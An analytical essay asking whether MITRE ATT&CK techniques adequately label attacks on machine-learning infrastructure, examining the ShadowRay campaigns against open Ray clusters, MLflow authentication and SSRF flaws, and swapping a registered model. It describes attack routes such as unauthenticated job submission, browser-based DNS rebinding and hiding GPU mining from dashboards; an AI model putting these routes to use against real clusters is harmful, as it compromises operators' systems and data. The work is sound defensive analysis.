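# Do generic MITRE ATT&amp;CK techniques adequately describe attacks on machine-learning workflows?

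## What is an ATT&amp;CK technique for, and when is one adequate?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers behave when they break into computer networks. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, started it in 2013 and revises it about twice a year. Security teams use its entries as a shared vocabulary. Analysts tag incidents with them, engineers plan alerts around them, and managers count how many a product covers.

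Companies that build machine-learning (ML) models use a chain of systems, called the ML workflow, to schedule training jobs, record experiments, store finished models and serve them to users. Attackers have broken into these systems. Analysts usually describe the first step of such an attack with the ATT&CK technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application" (T1190), which also covers attacks on mail servers, VPN appliances and routers. Whether such a broad technique is adequate depends on what a technique is for.

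ATT&CK began as an aid to detection. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a research project called FMX was studying whether data from Windows machines could reveal intruders who had already got in, and it needed a list of known attacker behaviours to test against. In MITRE's exercises, the attacking team used the list to plan, and the defending team used it to measure its own performance.

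### The parts of an entry

ATT&CK sorts behaviour first by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at one step, such as initial access (getting in) or exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of it. For example, dumping credentials from an operating system is a technique, and reading them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, is a sub-technique. A procedure is what a particular attacker did in a particular case. One procedure can involve several techniques. An intruder who uses the PowerShell scripting tool to inject code into LSASS and copy passwords from its memory has used three.

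MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), the entry for T1190, describes the exploitation of a weakness in an Internet-facing system to enter a network. The weakness can be "a software bug, a temporary glitch, or a misconfiguration". The inclusion of misconfiguration is important for ML servers because it means the entry covers software that works as its developers intended but that its owner has left open to the Internet. T1190 belongs to a single tactic, initial access, so whatever the intruder does next needs other labels. It applies to seven platforms (Windows, Linux, macOS, containers, network devices, rented cloud infrastructure and the ESXi virtualisation system) and has no sub-techniques. Its procedure examples cover more than 70 groups, campaigns and tools. They include ShadowRay (a campaign against clusters running the Ray framework), Russian military hackers exploiting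 a mail program, and criminals exploiting Oracle business software.

The rest of the entry is for defenders. MITRE links T1190 to eight mitigations, which are classes of control described without reference to any vendor's product, such as software updates (M1051) and limits on network access (M1035). Detection guidance was free text until version 18, when MITRE replaced it with two new kinds of object, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes a detection strategy as a high-level approach to detecting a technique and an analytic as the platform-specific part beneath it. T1190 has one strategy, DET0080, and seven analytics, most of which trace a chain of events from a suspicious request to an unexpected process on the server.

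Version 20 of Enterprise ATT&CK, the part that deals with company networks and the cloud, was released on 13 October 2026. It has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics and 44 mitigations (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Techniques and sub-techniques total 706, so there is about one detection strategy for each, with two or three analytics under it. The 44 mitigations, however, are classes shared across the whole catalogue, and there were already 41 of them in March 2020. A mitigation can therefore be specific to an attack only in the sentence or two that MITRE writes when linking it to a technique.

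### How specific a technique should be

Strom, Applebaum and colleagues give the fullest account of MITRE's reasoning in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018, revised 2020), a paper on the catalogue's design. They place ATT&CK at a middle level of abstraction. Higher-level models, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, divide an attack into phases and are too coarse to connect an attacker's action with a log source or a control. Lower-level databases of individual exploits and malware samples are detailed but contain little information about when or why an attacker would use them. On this view, a technique should describe behaviour at the level where defenders can match it to defences, and breadth is a fault only when it prevents that match.

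The paper uses T1190 as its example of the most general kind of technique, one that applies to many platforms in much the same way. The paper's reason is that T1190 "depends on vulnerable software". That describes an attack on an unpatched mail server well, but an attack on an open Ray cluster less well, since the cluster's code may have no flaw to exploit.

When MITRE's staff learn of a new behaviour, they can create a technique, add a sub-technique under an existing one, or widen an existing entry to cover it. According to Strom and colleagues, the choice depends on whether the behaviour serves a different goal, whether attackers carry it out differently, whether defenders need different data to detect it or different controls to stop it, and whether defenders would think of it as separate. If the behaviour is not conceptually different in how attackers perform it or how defenders counter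 it, it probably belongs in an existing entry.

The paper works through two cases that both bear on ML systems. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a badly written web form, became a detail of T1190 and did not get its own entry. Its variants differ little in how defenders detect or prevent them. It also exploits a vulnerability and is "not a benign behavior that an adversary could use for some purpose". Process injection, the loading of code into a program that is already running, did get its own entry. Legitimate software does the same thing, which makes mitigation hard, and detecting it takes live data about running processes. Benign use was one of several considerations in each case.

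MITRE also asks for evidence, and its rules appear to have tightened. The 2020 paper allows four grades: behaviour reported in public sources; behaviour known from non-public reports; behaviour that is probably happening but is underreported; and, at MITRE's discretion, published offensive research with no known use by real attackers. *Contribute*, MITRE's current guidance for outside contributors, rules out the last grade. MITRE does not accept hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations or behaviour that only red teams (testers playing the attacker) have used. A proposal must cite real use, name the closest existing entry and explain how the new behaviour differs from it. MITRE still states elsewhere that it draws on public research into new techniques, because attackers tend to adopt them quickly. For new proposals, it is safer to assume the stricter rule, under which a proof of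 concept against a model server does not qualify until a real attacker has used it.

### The systems that attackers reach

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a program over many machines. In Ray's documentation, a job submission consists of a command, such as one that starts a Python script, and a runtime environment, which specifies the files and packages the script needs. The user can send both over HTTP from a computer outside the cluster, and Ray runs the command, as it is designed to do. According to Ray's *Security* guide, anyone who can reach the ports of the dashboard, the jobs service or the interactive client can run any code on the cluster, and Ray does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit. The developers leave isolation to whoever operates the cluster. Since version 2.52.0 Ray has supported token authentication, which the developers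 present as an extra layer on top of a controlled network. Submitting a job is thus a benign behaviour that an attacker can use for some purpose, so by the reasoning above it is closer to process injection than to SQL injection.

MLflow keeps the records of model development, and it has three main stores of interest to an attacker. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* describes the first two, a database of experiments and runs and an artifact store for large files, including model weights. A tracking server gives a team access to both. The third is the model registry, which numbers the versions of each model. Users can attach a movable name such as "champion" to one version and point production systems at that name, so moving the name changes the model that customers get without altering any model file. By default, the tracking server accepts connections only from its own machine. For production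 use, MLflow's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy or a VPN in front of it to handle authentication, and they warn that a server passing files to and from storage gives its users access to every artifact the server can reach. A stored model can also carry code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1643* (2026), a vulnerability notice covering MLflow 1.1.0 to 2.14.1, concerns malicious scikit-learn models that could run code on the computer of anyone who later used them.

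An inference server loads a trained model and answers requests to it. Two common ones are NVIDIA's Triton and the open-source vLLM. Their everyday traffic looks like that of any web service, with clients sending text or images and receiving predictions. Running code can also be part of normal operation. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that some Triton backends, the components that run particular kinds of model, execute code from the model repository with the same file, network and credential access as their process. Triton does not sandbox this code. Anyone who can write to the repository may therefore be able to run programs on the server, so NVIDIA tells operators to restrict write access. In vLLM, the API key protects only requests under certain paths, and many other sensitive functions on the same server require no authentication.

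A checkpoint store holds copies of a model saved during or after training. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes a checkpoint as containing the model's weights, the optimizer state (values the training algorithm needs to continue) and other metadata, so that a job can resume after a failure. A large model's checkpoint is a set of files. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* writes at least one per training process, and the processes save and load them in parallel. The store is ordinary file or cloud storage and does not run code. Its normal traffic makes theft harder for defenders to spot, because many machines read large amounts of data at once when a job restarts, and a thief copying the model reads the same files.

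### Three tests of adequacy

An ATT&CK entry has a definition, guidance on detection and a list of mitigations. One part can be adequate when another is not, so each needs its own test.

A technique passes the classification test if it gives an attack a clear and consistent label. Two analysts who read the same account of an incident should choose the same technique, and its definition should plainly cover what happened. This is the test that matters to people who count incidents or compare attackers.

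The detection test is whether the guidance under the label lets defenders tell the attack from normal work. The test should not be too strict, because many behaviours in the catalogue make poor alerts, as Strom and colleagues point out. An intruder may run the Windows command `ipconfig` to learn about a network, but technicians also run it to diagnose connection problems, so keeping a record of its use may be enough. Strom and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to cover every procedure under a technique. They think detection guidance should give enough information to point defenders toward useful methods. An entry therefore fails the test if a team that follows it would collect the wrong records or wait for signs that the attack does not leave.

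A technique passes the control test if its mitigations include a measure that would have stopped the attack. Measures that only limit the damage afterwards are useful but do not pass. Neither does advice so general that an operator could follow it in good faith and still be vulnerable to the same attack. The design paper accepts that some techniques have no mitigation, so a technique can be excused for lacking one, unless the developers of the attacked software already recommend a control that works.

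Two case studies in the *Blog Posts* of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group within MITRE, support keeping classification and detection separate. In one, the Center examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone did not show how deep or how good the detection was. In the other, on the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, it found that high technique coverage could hide gaps in the underlying detections. Both studies concern Windows, where defenders have used ATT&CK the longest. There is little reason to expect labels to be a better guide to detection on ML systems, which are newer to most security teams.

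When a technique fails a test, MITRE does not necessarily need to add a new one. It can instead add an analytic to T1190, for example, or rewrite the sentence that links a mitigation to it. A new technique or sub-technique makes most sense where the existing definition does not fit the behaviour, or where the detections and controls differ so much from the rest of the entry that defenders would treat the behaviour separately.

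Suppose a company deliberately opens its Ray jobs service to the Internet so that contractors can submit work, but sets no authentication. A stranger submits a job that mines cryptocurrency. This attack is easy to label as T1190, because the service faces the Internet, leaving it without authentication is a misconfiguration, and ATT&CK already lists ShadowRay under that technique. It is harder to detect, because the stranger's request is well formed and succeeds at the first attempt, and Ray responds by starting a Python program, as it does for the contractors. An analyst looking for a burst of server errors, or for a process that Ray does not normally start, may miss the attack.

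The eight mitigations under T1190 are little more help. Under M1035, the company would check that its public services are meant to be public, but this service is. There may be no patch to install. Restricting outbound traffic could cut the miner off from its operator, but only after the stranger's code is already running. Requiring users to authenticate before submitting a job would have kept the stranger out, but none of the mitigations mentions authentication.

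## How does ATT&CK describe the attacks on Ray clusters?

Attackers have been submitting jobs to other people's Ray clusters since at least September 2023. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) covers the first known campaign (C0045) and links it to ten techniques. All ten links are based on one March 2024 report by the security company Oligo Security, so readers can check each one against that report.

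### Ray's job interface and the disputed vulnerability

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and any number of worker nodes. The head node runs a web dashboard and a jobs service, both normally on port 8265. When a user sends the jobs service a command, the head node starts it. If the command launches a program written for Ray, that program can request processors and GPUs on the worker nodes from the scheduler and send each node part of the work. A single HTTP request can therefore use the whole cluster. The dashboard also keeps a history of past jobs, with their commands and output.

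Ray does not isolate the jobs on a cluster from one another, so an outsider's job has the same access as a legitimate user's. Ray's developers advise anyone who needs isolation to run separate clusters.

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, which maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. It disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which is that the jobs service has no authorisation check. NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes it as a way for a remote attacker to run arbitrary code by submitting a job. The entry also includes Anyscale's reply that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

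Anyscale's argument is reasonable, because Ray is meant to run the code that users send, and a patch that prevented this would make it useless. According to Oligo Security, the company accepted that authorisation was missing and called it technical debt, but postponed the work because it was complex and might break existing deployments. The counterargument is that many users deploy Ray unsafely, even if the code works as designed. Oligo's researchers found that the official Kubernetes guide encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network interface, and the industry experts they consulted did not know that the dashboard had a jobs interface.

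The dispute also made the problem harder to see, because many scanners ignore CVE entries tagged as disputed. The CVE Program, which assigns the identifiers, takes no side when it applies that tag. The NIST entry also describes the weakness poorly. It classes the weakness as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, but the service runs any command it receives.

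### The ten rows of C0045

MITRE created the ShadowRay record in December 2024 and has left it at version 1.0. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay (C0045)*, a data file for version 19 of the catalogue, contains the same ten techniques. The table shows each technique's name next to the reported behaviour.

| ATT&CK label | What the attackers did | How well the label fits |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Sent jobs to Ray dashboards open to the Internet | Fits as a misconfiguration, but omits the jobs service |
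| Python (T1059.006) | Opened reverse shells with a Python module | Fits, but omits that Ray started the program |
| Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004) | Ran commands in interactive and reverse shells | Does not fit |
| Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | Downloaded a script meant to gain root access | Doubtful, since no exploited flaw is known |
| Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) | Downloaded the XMRig cryptocurrency miner | Fits |
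| Encrypted/Encoded File (T1027.013) | Hid Python code in a job with Base64 encoding | Loose, since the code was part of a command |
| Obtain Capabilities: Tool (T1588.002) | Used XMRig and Interactsh, both publicly available | Fits, but omits what Interactsh was for |
| /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008) | Printed the file of password hashes | Fits, but omits that the command was a Ray job |
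| Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) | Mined cryptocurrency on the clusters' GPUs | Fits |
| System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | Made machines look up a domain that the attackers watched | Doubtful |

The mining rows are the most straightforward. Oligo Security found XMRig, NBMiner and a miner written in Java, and one attacker had ranked 148th among 3,216 participants in a mining pool. Attackers want the clusters' GPUs because renting one of the larger machines from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year. Compute Hijacking describes the mining well. Ingress Tool Transfer also fits, but it doesn't capture that some copies of XMRig ran only in memory, which would matter to anyone searching the disk for the file.

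Judging by the evidence MITRE cites, T1546.004 is the wrong label. The technique involves changing the files that a Unix shell reads when it starts, so that the attacker's commands run each time someone opens a shell. MITRE writes in support only that the attackers executed commands in shells, and the 2024 report describes no changes to those files. The report does present reverse shells, connections that a victim's machine opens to the attacker, as a means of keeping access, which may explain MITRE's choice. The usual label for running commands in a Unix shell is T1059.004. A defender who relied on MITRE's label would check configuration files that the attackers probably hadn't changed.

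The privilege escalation row has a different problem. T1068 requires the attacker to exploit a software vulnerability. Oligo Security describes an open-source script for gaining root access but does not identify a vulnerability that the script exploited, and it is unclear whether the script worked. Oligo also reports that the attackers tried to use `sudo`, the usual Linux command for running something as root, on a machine that did not have it. Many of the clusters already ran with root privileges. On Linux, normally only root can read the file of password hashes, so the jobs that printed it probably did not need to escalate.

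T1016 covers inspecting a machine's network settings, such as its addresses and routes. In ShadowRay, the attackers submitted a job that made the machine look up a domain name belonging to Interactsh, a free service that notifies its user of such lookups. MITRE gives the purpose as learning the machine's IP address. However, the attackers already had an address to send the job to, and the service may have seen only the address of a DNS resolver, since lookups usually arrive through one. The lookup was more useful for confirming that the job had run, and therefore that the cluster would accept further commands. A label for vulnerability scanning would describe that purpose better.

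The encoding row has smaller problems. MITRE calls the code "Base64-encrypted", but Base64 is an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The encoded text was part of a command, not a separate file, so Command Obfuscation (T1027.010) looks like a closer match.

Even if these rows were corrected, none of the ten would describe the attackers submitting jobs to Ray. The password theft, the Interactsh lookups and several reverse shells all appear in Ray's job history, which means the attackers ran them by submitting jobs. T1190 covers entry, and T1059.006 identifies the programming language as Python, which is of little help on a system that runs Python all day. An analyst working from the ten rows would have no reason to open the job history, where much of the evidence was.

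### Secrets and models that have no row

Oligo Security also found that the compromised clusters held credentials the attackers could have taken, including production database credentials, private SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack accounts. Hugging Face tokens would have let an intruder replace the models a company had published there. In at least one cluster, the component that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights over Kubernetes.

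C0045 has no separate row for any of this and refers to it only in the T1190 row, where MITRE writes that the attackers exploited Ray servers partly "to expose sensitive data". That places a consequence of the intrusion under initial access, the tactic for getting in.

Leaving these rows out is mostly defensible. A technique describes something an attacker did, and for most of the secrets the report establishes only that an intruder could have read them. Password hashes are the clear exception, because the job history shows attackers printing them, and MITRE gave them a row. The report warns that attackers could have stolen models or corrupted them during training, but it describes no case in which they did, so the evidence on models is weaker than some summaries of the campaign suggest. ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has its own account of the campaign.

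If there had been evidence that the credentials were stolen, ATT&CK could have described the theft without a new technique. Its Unsecured Credentials technique (T1552) already has sub-techniques for passwords in files and for private keys. Another sub-technique, defined in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1552.007 Container API*, covers credentials obtained through the Docker or Kubernetes interfaces, which would fit an intruder who used those administrator rights to read Kubernetes secrets. Still, a company that used C0045 as a checklist after an intrusion would find nothing in it about replacing its API tokens, which may have been worth more than the stolen computing time.

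### Choosing a label for the way in

T1190 is a defensible label for the entry step because MITRE counts a misconfiguration as a weakness. An analyst can use it without deciding whether the weakness behind CVE-2023-48022 is the missing authorisation check, as the researchers argue, or the operator's decision to open the port, as Anyscale argues.

MITRE ATT&CK's *External Remote Services* (T1133, 2017) fits about as well. Most of the entry concerns VPNs and similar gateways, which attackers usually enter with stolen credentials. But it also covers entry through "an exposed service that doesn't require authentication", and gives the Docker and Kubernetes interfaces and the Kubernetes dashboard as examples. Ray's dashboard is the same kind of service, because anyone who can reach it can use it to start programs.

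MITRE has placed three similar cases under T1133. Attackers started the Doki and Kinsing malware through open Docker interfaces, and the Hildegard malware came in through a Kubernetes component that allowed anonymous access. It is hard to see why starting a program through an open Docker server counts as using a remote service (T1133), while doing the same through an open Ray server counts as exploiting an application (T1190). The reason may be that Ray's problem has a CVE number and an unprotected Docker port generally does not. But the definition of T1190 does not require a CVE, and Ray's is disputed.

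T1190 therefore does worse on the classification test. Two analysts who read the 2024 report without looking at C0045 could reasonably choose different techniques. MITRE's choice settles the classification for Ray, but an attack on another open scheduler, with no such precedent, could be classified under either technique. Someone counting attacks on unprotected control interfaces would have to search under both techniques and then read the cases.

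The Docker cases also show how ATT&CK can separate entry from execution. MITRE gives Kinsing and Hildegard a second label, Container Administration Command, for the programs they ran after gaining entry. MITRE ATT&CK's *Container Administration Command* (2021) defines this technique (T1609) as the abuse of a container administration service to execute commands within a container. It mentions the command that an attacker specifies when deploying a container, which is much like the command in a Ray job. But a Ray cluster need not use containers, and its jobs service does not administer them, so T1609 as written does not cover Ray. ATT&CK therefore has a label for the misuse of a legitimate control interface in attacks on Docker, but only the label for Python in attacks on Ray.

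Container Orchestration Job (T1053.007) fits the submission of a Ray job less well than its name suggests. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2021) applies the sub-technique to attackers who use Kubernetes or a similar tool to deploy malicious containers on a schedule, or to keep a set number of them running. A submitted Ray job normally runs once, as soon as it can, and may not involve a container. The sub-technique also describes execution and persistence, so it could not replace T1190 as the label for initial access. The guidance in MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Malicious Kubernetes CronJob Scheduling* (2025) starts from the creation of a CronJob, Kubernetes' form of scheduled task, and a job sent directly to Ray does not create one. T1053.007 would apply if an intruder then set up a CronJob in the Kubernetes cluster beneath Ray.

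The choice is harder when the attacker is already inside the company's network. T1190 no longer applies, because the Ray cluster does not face the Internet. The obvious replacement is Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210), which covers exploiting a vulnerable service to move between internal systems. The examples in MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation of Remote Services* (2018) are flaws in file-sharing, remote-desktop, database and web services. T1210 is about software errors and, unlike T1190, does not explicitly mention misconfiguration. An unauthenticated Ray cluster on an internal network may not be misconfigured, since Ray's developers intend it to run on a controlled network. An intruder who submits a job there does what the company's own engineers do every day, and none of the five labels (T1190, T1133, T1609, T1053.007 and T1210) describes this properly.

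### ShadowRay 2.0

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign, which they found in early November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. Both work at Oligo, which sells software for detecting this kind of attack. The new attackers, who called themselves IronErn440, were unconnected with the first group but entered in the same way. They sent many Ray servers a small test job that contacted Interactsh, then sent further jobs to those that responded. When a job failed, they could read the error message in Ray's job history and correct their code.

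The attackers' next step had no counterpart in the 2024 report. One job got a list of every working machine in the cluster from Ray, then used Ray's scheduler to run the malware on each of them. Assigning work to a particular machine is a normal Ray feature, so the attackers needed no exploit or password to spread. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this lateral movement, which means moving from one system to another inside a network. T1210 does not describe it, because no exploit was involved. Software Deployment Tools (T1072) comes closer, because it covers attackers who take over a central system that administrators use to run commands on many machines. Arguably, the attackers did not move at all, since Ray treats the cluster as a single computer and any large training job uses the same machines.

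Most of what the attackers did afterwards is common in attacks on Linux systems, and ATT&CK has had labels for it for years. They scheduled a task to download their script again every 15 minutes, disguised the miner as a system service and added their own SSH key to the root account. They also put malicious commands in `.bashrc`, one of the files that a Unix shell reads when it starts, so T1546.004 fits this campaign even though it was the wrong label for the first. MITRE's procedure examples for T1190 include the first campaign but not this one.

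Other details were specific to these clusters. The attackers took about 60 percent of the processors to make the slowdown less obvious. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Compute Hijacking is still the correct label, but it doesn't convey that the cluster's own monitoring might miss the theft.

The evidence on stolen data is also stronger than in 2024, but only for credentials. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers found and exfiltrated passwords for a MySQL database, which would justify a T1552 row. Some machines also held model weights, and one server had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied these files, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report that they did.

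Accounts of the campaign often confuse the number of exposed servers with the number of compromised ones. For the first campaign, Oligo Security reported thousands of compromised servers in one place and hundreds of compromised clusters in another, which can both be true because a cluster contains many machines. For the second, Lumelsky and Elbaz give both "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000" exposed servers, using data from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the Internet. They confirmed that some of these servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but did not say how many, and some of the rest were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* describes a campaign "to compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally", but no count of actual victims supports that number.

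### An attack through the browser

A later vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, lets an attacker submit jobs to a Ray server that is not exposed to the Internet. Ray's developers had tried to stop web pages from submitting jobs by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header, the text a program uses to identify itself, began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), which reproduces Ray's own advisory, explains that scripts on a page in Firefox or Safari can change that header. Scripts in Chrome cannot, because a bug makes Chrome depart from the web standard.

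The attacker combines this with DNS rebinding. A developer opens a malicious page or sees a malicious advertisement, and the attacker then points the page's domain name to an address on the developer's own computer or network. The browser still treats that address as the same site, so it lets the page's script send a job to Ray. The target can be a test copy of Ray on the developer's laptop or a cluster on the company's internal network.

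The CVE Program's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and lists all versions before 2.52.0 as affected. When the record came out in November 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew only of a proof of concept. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. This flaw has a conventional patch, unlike the one used in the ShadowRay campaigns.

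CISA's listing meets MITRE's requirement that real attackers have used a behaviour, but CISA does not publish details of the exploitation, so the listing contains too little to write a procedure example. It is not known, for instance, whether the attackers targeted laptops or clusters.

T1190 does not fit this attack, because the Ray server is not exposed to the Internet. The nearest label for the entry step is Drive-by Compromise (T1189), which covers attackers who get in when a user visits a website. Those attackers typically exploit the browser, whereas here the browser only passes the job on. The same malicious job, sent to the same Ray service, would get T1190 if it came straight from the Internet and T1189 if it came through a developer's browser. If it came from a compromised machine inside the network, an analyst might choose T1210 because no other technique fits better. These labels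 record the attacker's route, which helps in deciding where to block it, but an analyst could not use any one of them to find every case where someone abused Ray's jobs service.

### The authentication that Ray has added

Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, which, when enabled, rejects any request that lacks a secret shared by the whole cluster. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), Emre Saglam of Anyscale acknowledged that open-source Ray had until then enforced no authentication on its dashboard or programming interfaces, and described the new feature as opt-out. However, it is disabled by default, according to Ray's *Token Authentication* and its advisory on the browser flaw. An operator who upgraded to 2.52.0 without changing any settings was safe from the browser attack, but anyone with network access could still use the jobs service.

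The developers are changing the default in stages. Since version 2.59, Ray has created a token automatically when a Python script starts a new cluster on its own machine. If an operator starts a head node from the command line, has no token on the machine, and hasn't asked for authentication, Ray issues a warning and starts the cluster without authentication, according to its documentation for the current release. Version 2.61, which had not been released as of November 2026, will extend authentication to every cluster, though operators will be able to turn it off. Older clusters will stay open until someone upgrades or reconfigures them.

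When authentication is on, Ray uses a token that does not expire and, by default, stores it as plain text in the user's home directory. An intruder who copied the token could submit jobs to a correctly configured cluster without exploiting a vulnerability or misconfiguration. ATT&CK would classify the theft as Unsecured Credentials and the use of the token perhaps as Valid Accounts (T1078), although the token belongs to the cluster and does not identify a person.

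## Which labels fit attacks on MLflow, model servers and stored checkpoints?

MLflow, like Ray, runs jobs for its users. Since July 2026, attackers have been checking whether they can reach MLflow's jobs interface without a password. They rely on a software bug, which makes the attack easier to classify than job submission on an open Ray cluster. ATT&CK's labels fit less well when an attacker replaces or copies a model.

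### Breaking into an MLflow server

CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* explains that MLflow's optional login mode protected only part of the server. MLflow's older functions use the web framework Flask, and its newer ones use FastAPI. On the FastAPI side, MLflow checked users' permissions for only one group of addresses and let every other request through. An administrator who turned the mode on would see a login prompt and assume the server was safe, but anyone who could reach it over the network could list, submit and cancel jobs. Attackers could also insert false traces, the records that teams use to judge how an AI application behaves.

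MLflow's developers released a fix in version 3.10.0 in February 2026, but the CVE entry came out only in May. CrowdSec, a security company that pools reports of attacks from its users, recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw on 20 July. Over 17 days it logged 352 signals from 129 IP addresses, though it does not say how many attackers got in. It says 79 percent of the attempts were aimed at infrastructure takeover, 17 percent at ransomware preparation and 5 percent at data theft. Those shares deserve some caution because the published exploit only requests the server's list of jobs, and CrowdSec does not explain how it inferred an aim from such a request.

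T1190 fits this attack when the server faces the Internet, and T1210 fits equally well when the server is internal. A related flaw, CVE-2026-0545, lets an intruder run code through the same interface if the operator has enabled job execution and approved at least one function for it. This next step is harder to label because ATT&CK describes it no better than it describes a Ray job.

Attackers have also exploited a flaw in the model registry. The registry can send webhooks, automatic messages that tell another system when a model changes, and can also send test messages. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, the server checked the address that a user supplied but then followed redirects to unchecked addresses and returned the reply. An attacker could therefore make MLflow query the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a rented machine its credentials,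 and read the answer. Arghire, in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that the security company watchTowr warned that attackers were stealing credentials this way within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August 2026.

Two existing labels, T1190 for the bug and Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) for the credential theft, cover almost all of this attack. Although the bug was in a model registry, watchTowr's warning concerns credentials and secrets. A victim would install the patch and replace the credentials, as it would for any other web application, so an ML-specific entry would add little. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar attacks on AI systems, which involved exploiting LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, harvesting credentials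 and mining cryptocurrency. ATT&CK has had labels for all three activities for years.

MLflow has also had path-traversal flaws, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the folder where the server should be working. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in how MLflow creates models. *CVE-2026-2033* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one in how it handles artifacts. Either flaw lets a stranger run code with the rights of the MLflow service. T1190 fits both flaws, though neither notice mentions attacks.

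A default password is harder to classify. MLflow's login mode had default credentials in a configuration file, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), so an attacker who knew them could act as the administrator. Default Accounts (T1078.001), a sub-technique of Valid Accounts, is a better label for this attack than T1190 because the attacker logs in with a valid password, although INCIBE calls it an authentication bypass, which suggests T1190. The Default Accounts label also points to the simplest fix, which is to change the password.

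### Replacing a registered model

Suppose a bank uses a model to spot fraudulent payments. The model is version 7 in the MLflow registry, and the payment system loads whichever version has the name "champion". An attacker with enough access to MLflow could overwrite the files of version 7, or register a version 8 and move the name to it. Either way, the payment system would load the attacker's model the next time it fetched "champion".

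NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in how MLflow handles large files uploaded in pieces. MLflow did not check whether the sender had permission to change the artifact, so one user could overwrite another's model on a server that handles files on its users' behalf. According to the entry, this could lead to "model supply chain poisoning" and to code execution when someone loads the altered model. The entry gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists 3.10.1.dev0 as affected, so operators would be wise to install a later release.

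No attacks using this flaw appear to have been publicly reported. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces a May 2026 assessment by CISA in *CVE-2026-2651 (GCVE-0-2026-2651)* (2026). CISA recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation. MITRE's rules for contributors require more evidence than this for a new technique, but it is enough to test whether existing techniques fit, and four are plausible.

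If the attacker wants certain fraudulent payments to go through, Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) is the best label. It covers changing stored data to influence a business process or decision, and it falls under the impact tactic, which groups attacks that disrupt or corrupt a victim's operations. A model file is stored data, and the bank uses it to make decisions. However, the technique suits ordinary records better. An auditor can compare an altered account balance with the correct one, but nobody can tell from a model's weights which numbers are wrong. The new model might even behave like the old one on every payment except the attacker's.

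Taint Shared Content (T1080) fits better if the new model carries code. The technique covers attackers who put malicious content in a shared location, such as a network drive or an internal code repository, so that it runs on the computers of people who open it. An artifact store is a shared location, and some model formats can run code as they load. ATT&CK places T1080 under lateral movement, and here the attacker does move from the MLflow server to the machines that load the model. But T1080 doesn't fit a model with changed weights and no code, because loading it gives the attacker no access to the machine.

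Implant Internal Image (T1525) is the closest match in form. An attacker plants malicious code in a cloud or container image in the victim's own registry, and the victim's systems later start that image. Like MLflow's registry, image registries have versions and names that can be reassigned from one version to another. But a model is not an image, so T1525 would apply only if the bank packaged its model in a container image and the attacker altered that image. T1525 is also a persistence technique, so it describes an attacker who wants to keep access to the bank's systems rather than change its decisions.

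Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) is usually the wrong label here, although the words "supply chain" in the NVD entry may lead some analysts to it. T1195 is an initial access technique for tampering with a product before the customer receives it. The attacker in the bank's case is already using the bank's MLflow server, and the bank is the victim. If the bank had bought the model from a supplier and the attacker had altered it on the supplier's server, T1195 would be right for the bank's incident report. The supplier would still need T1565.001 or T1080 for what happened on its server.

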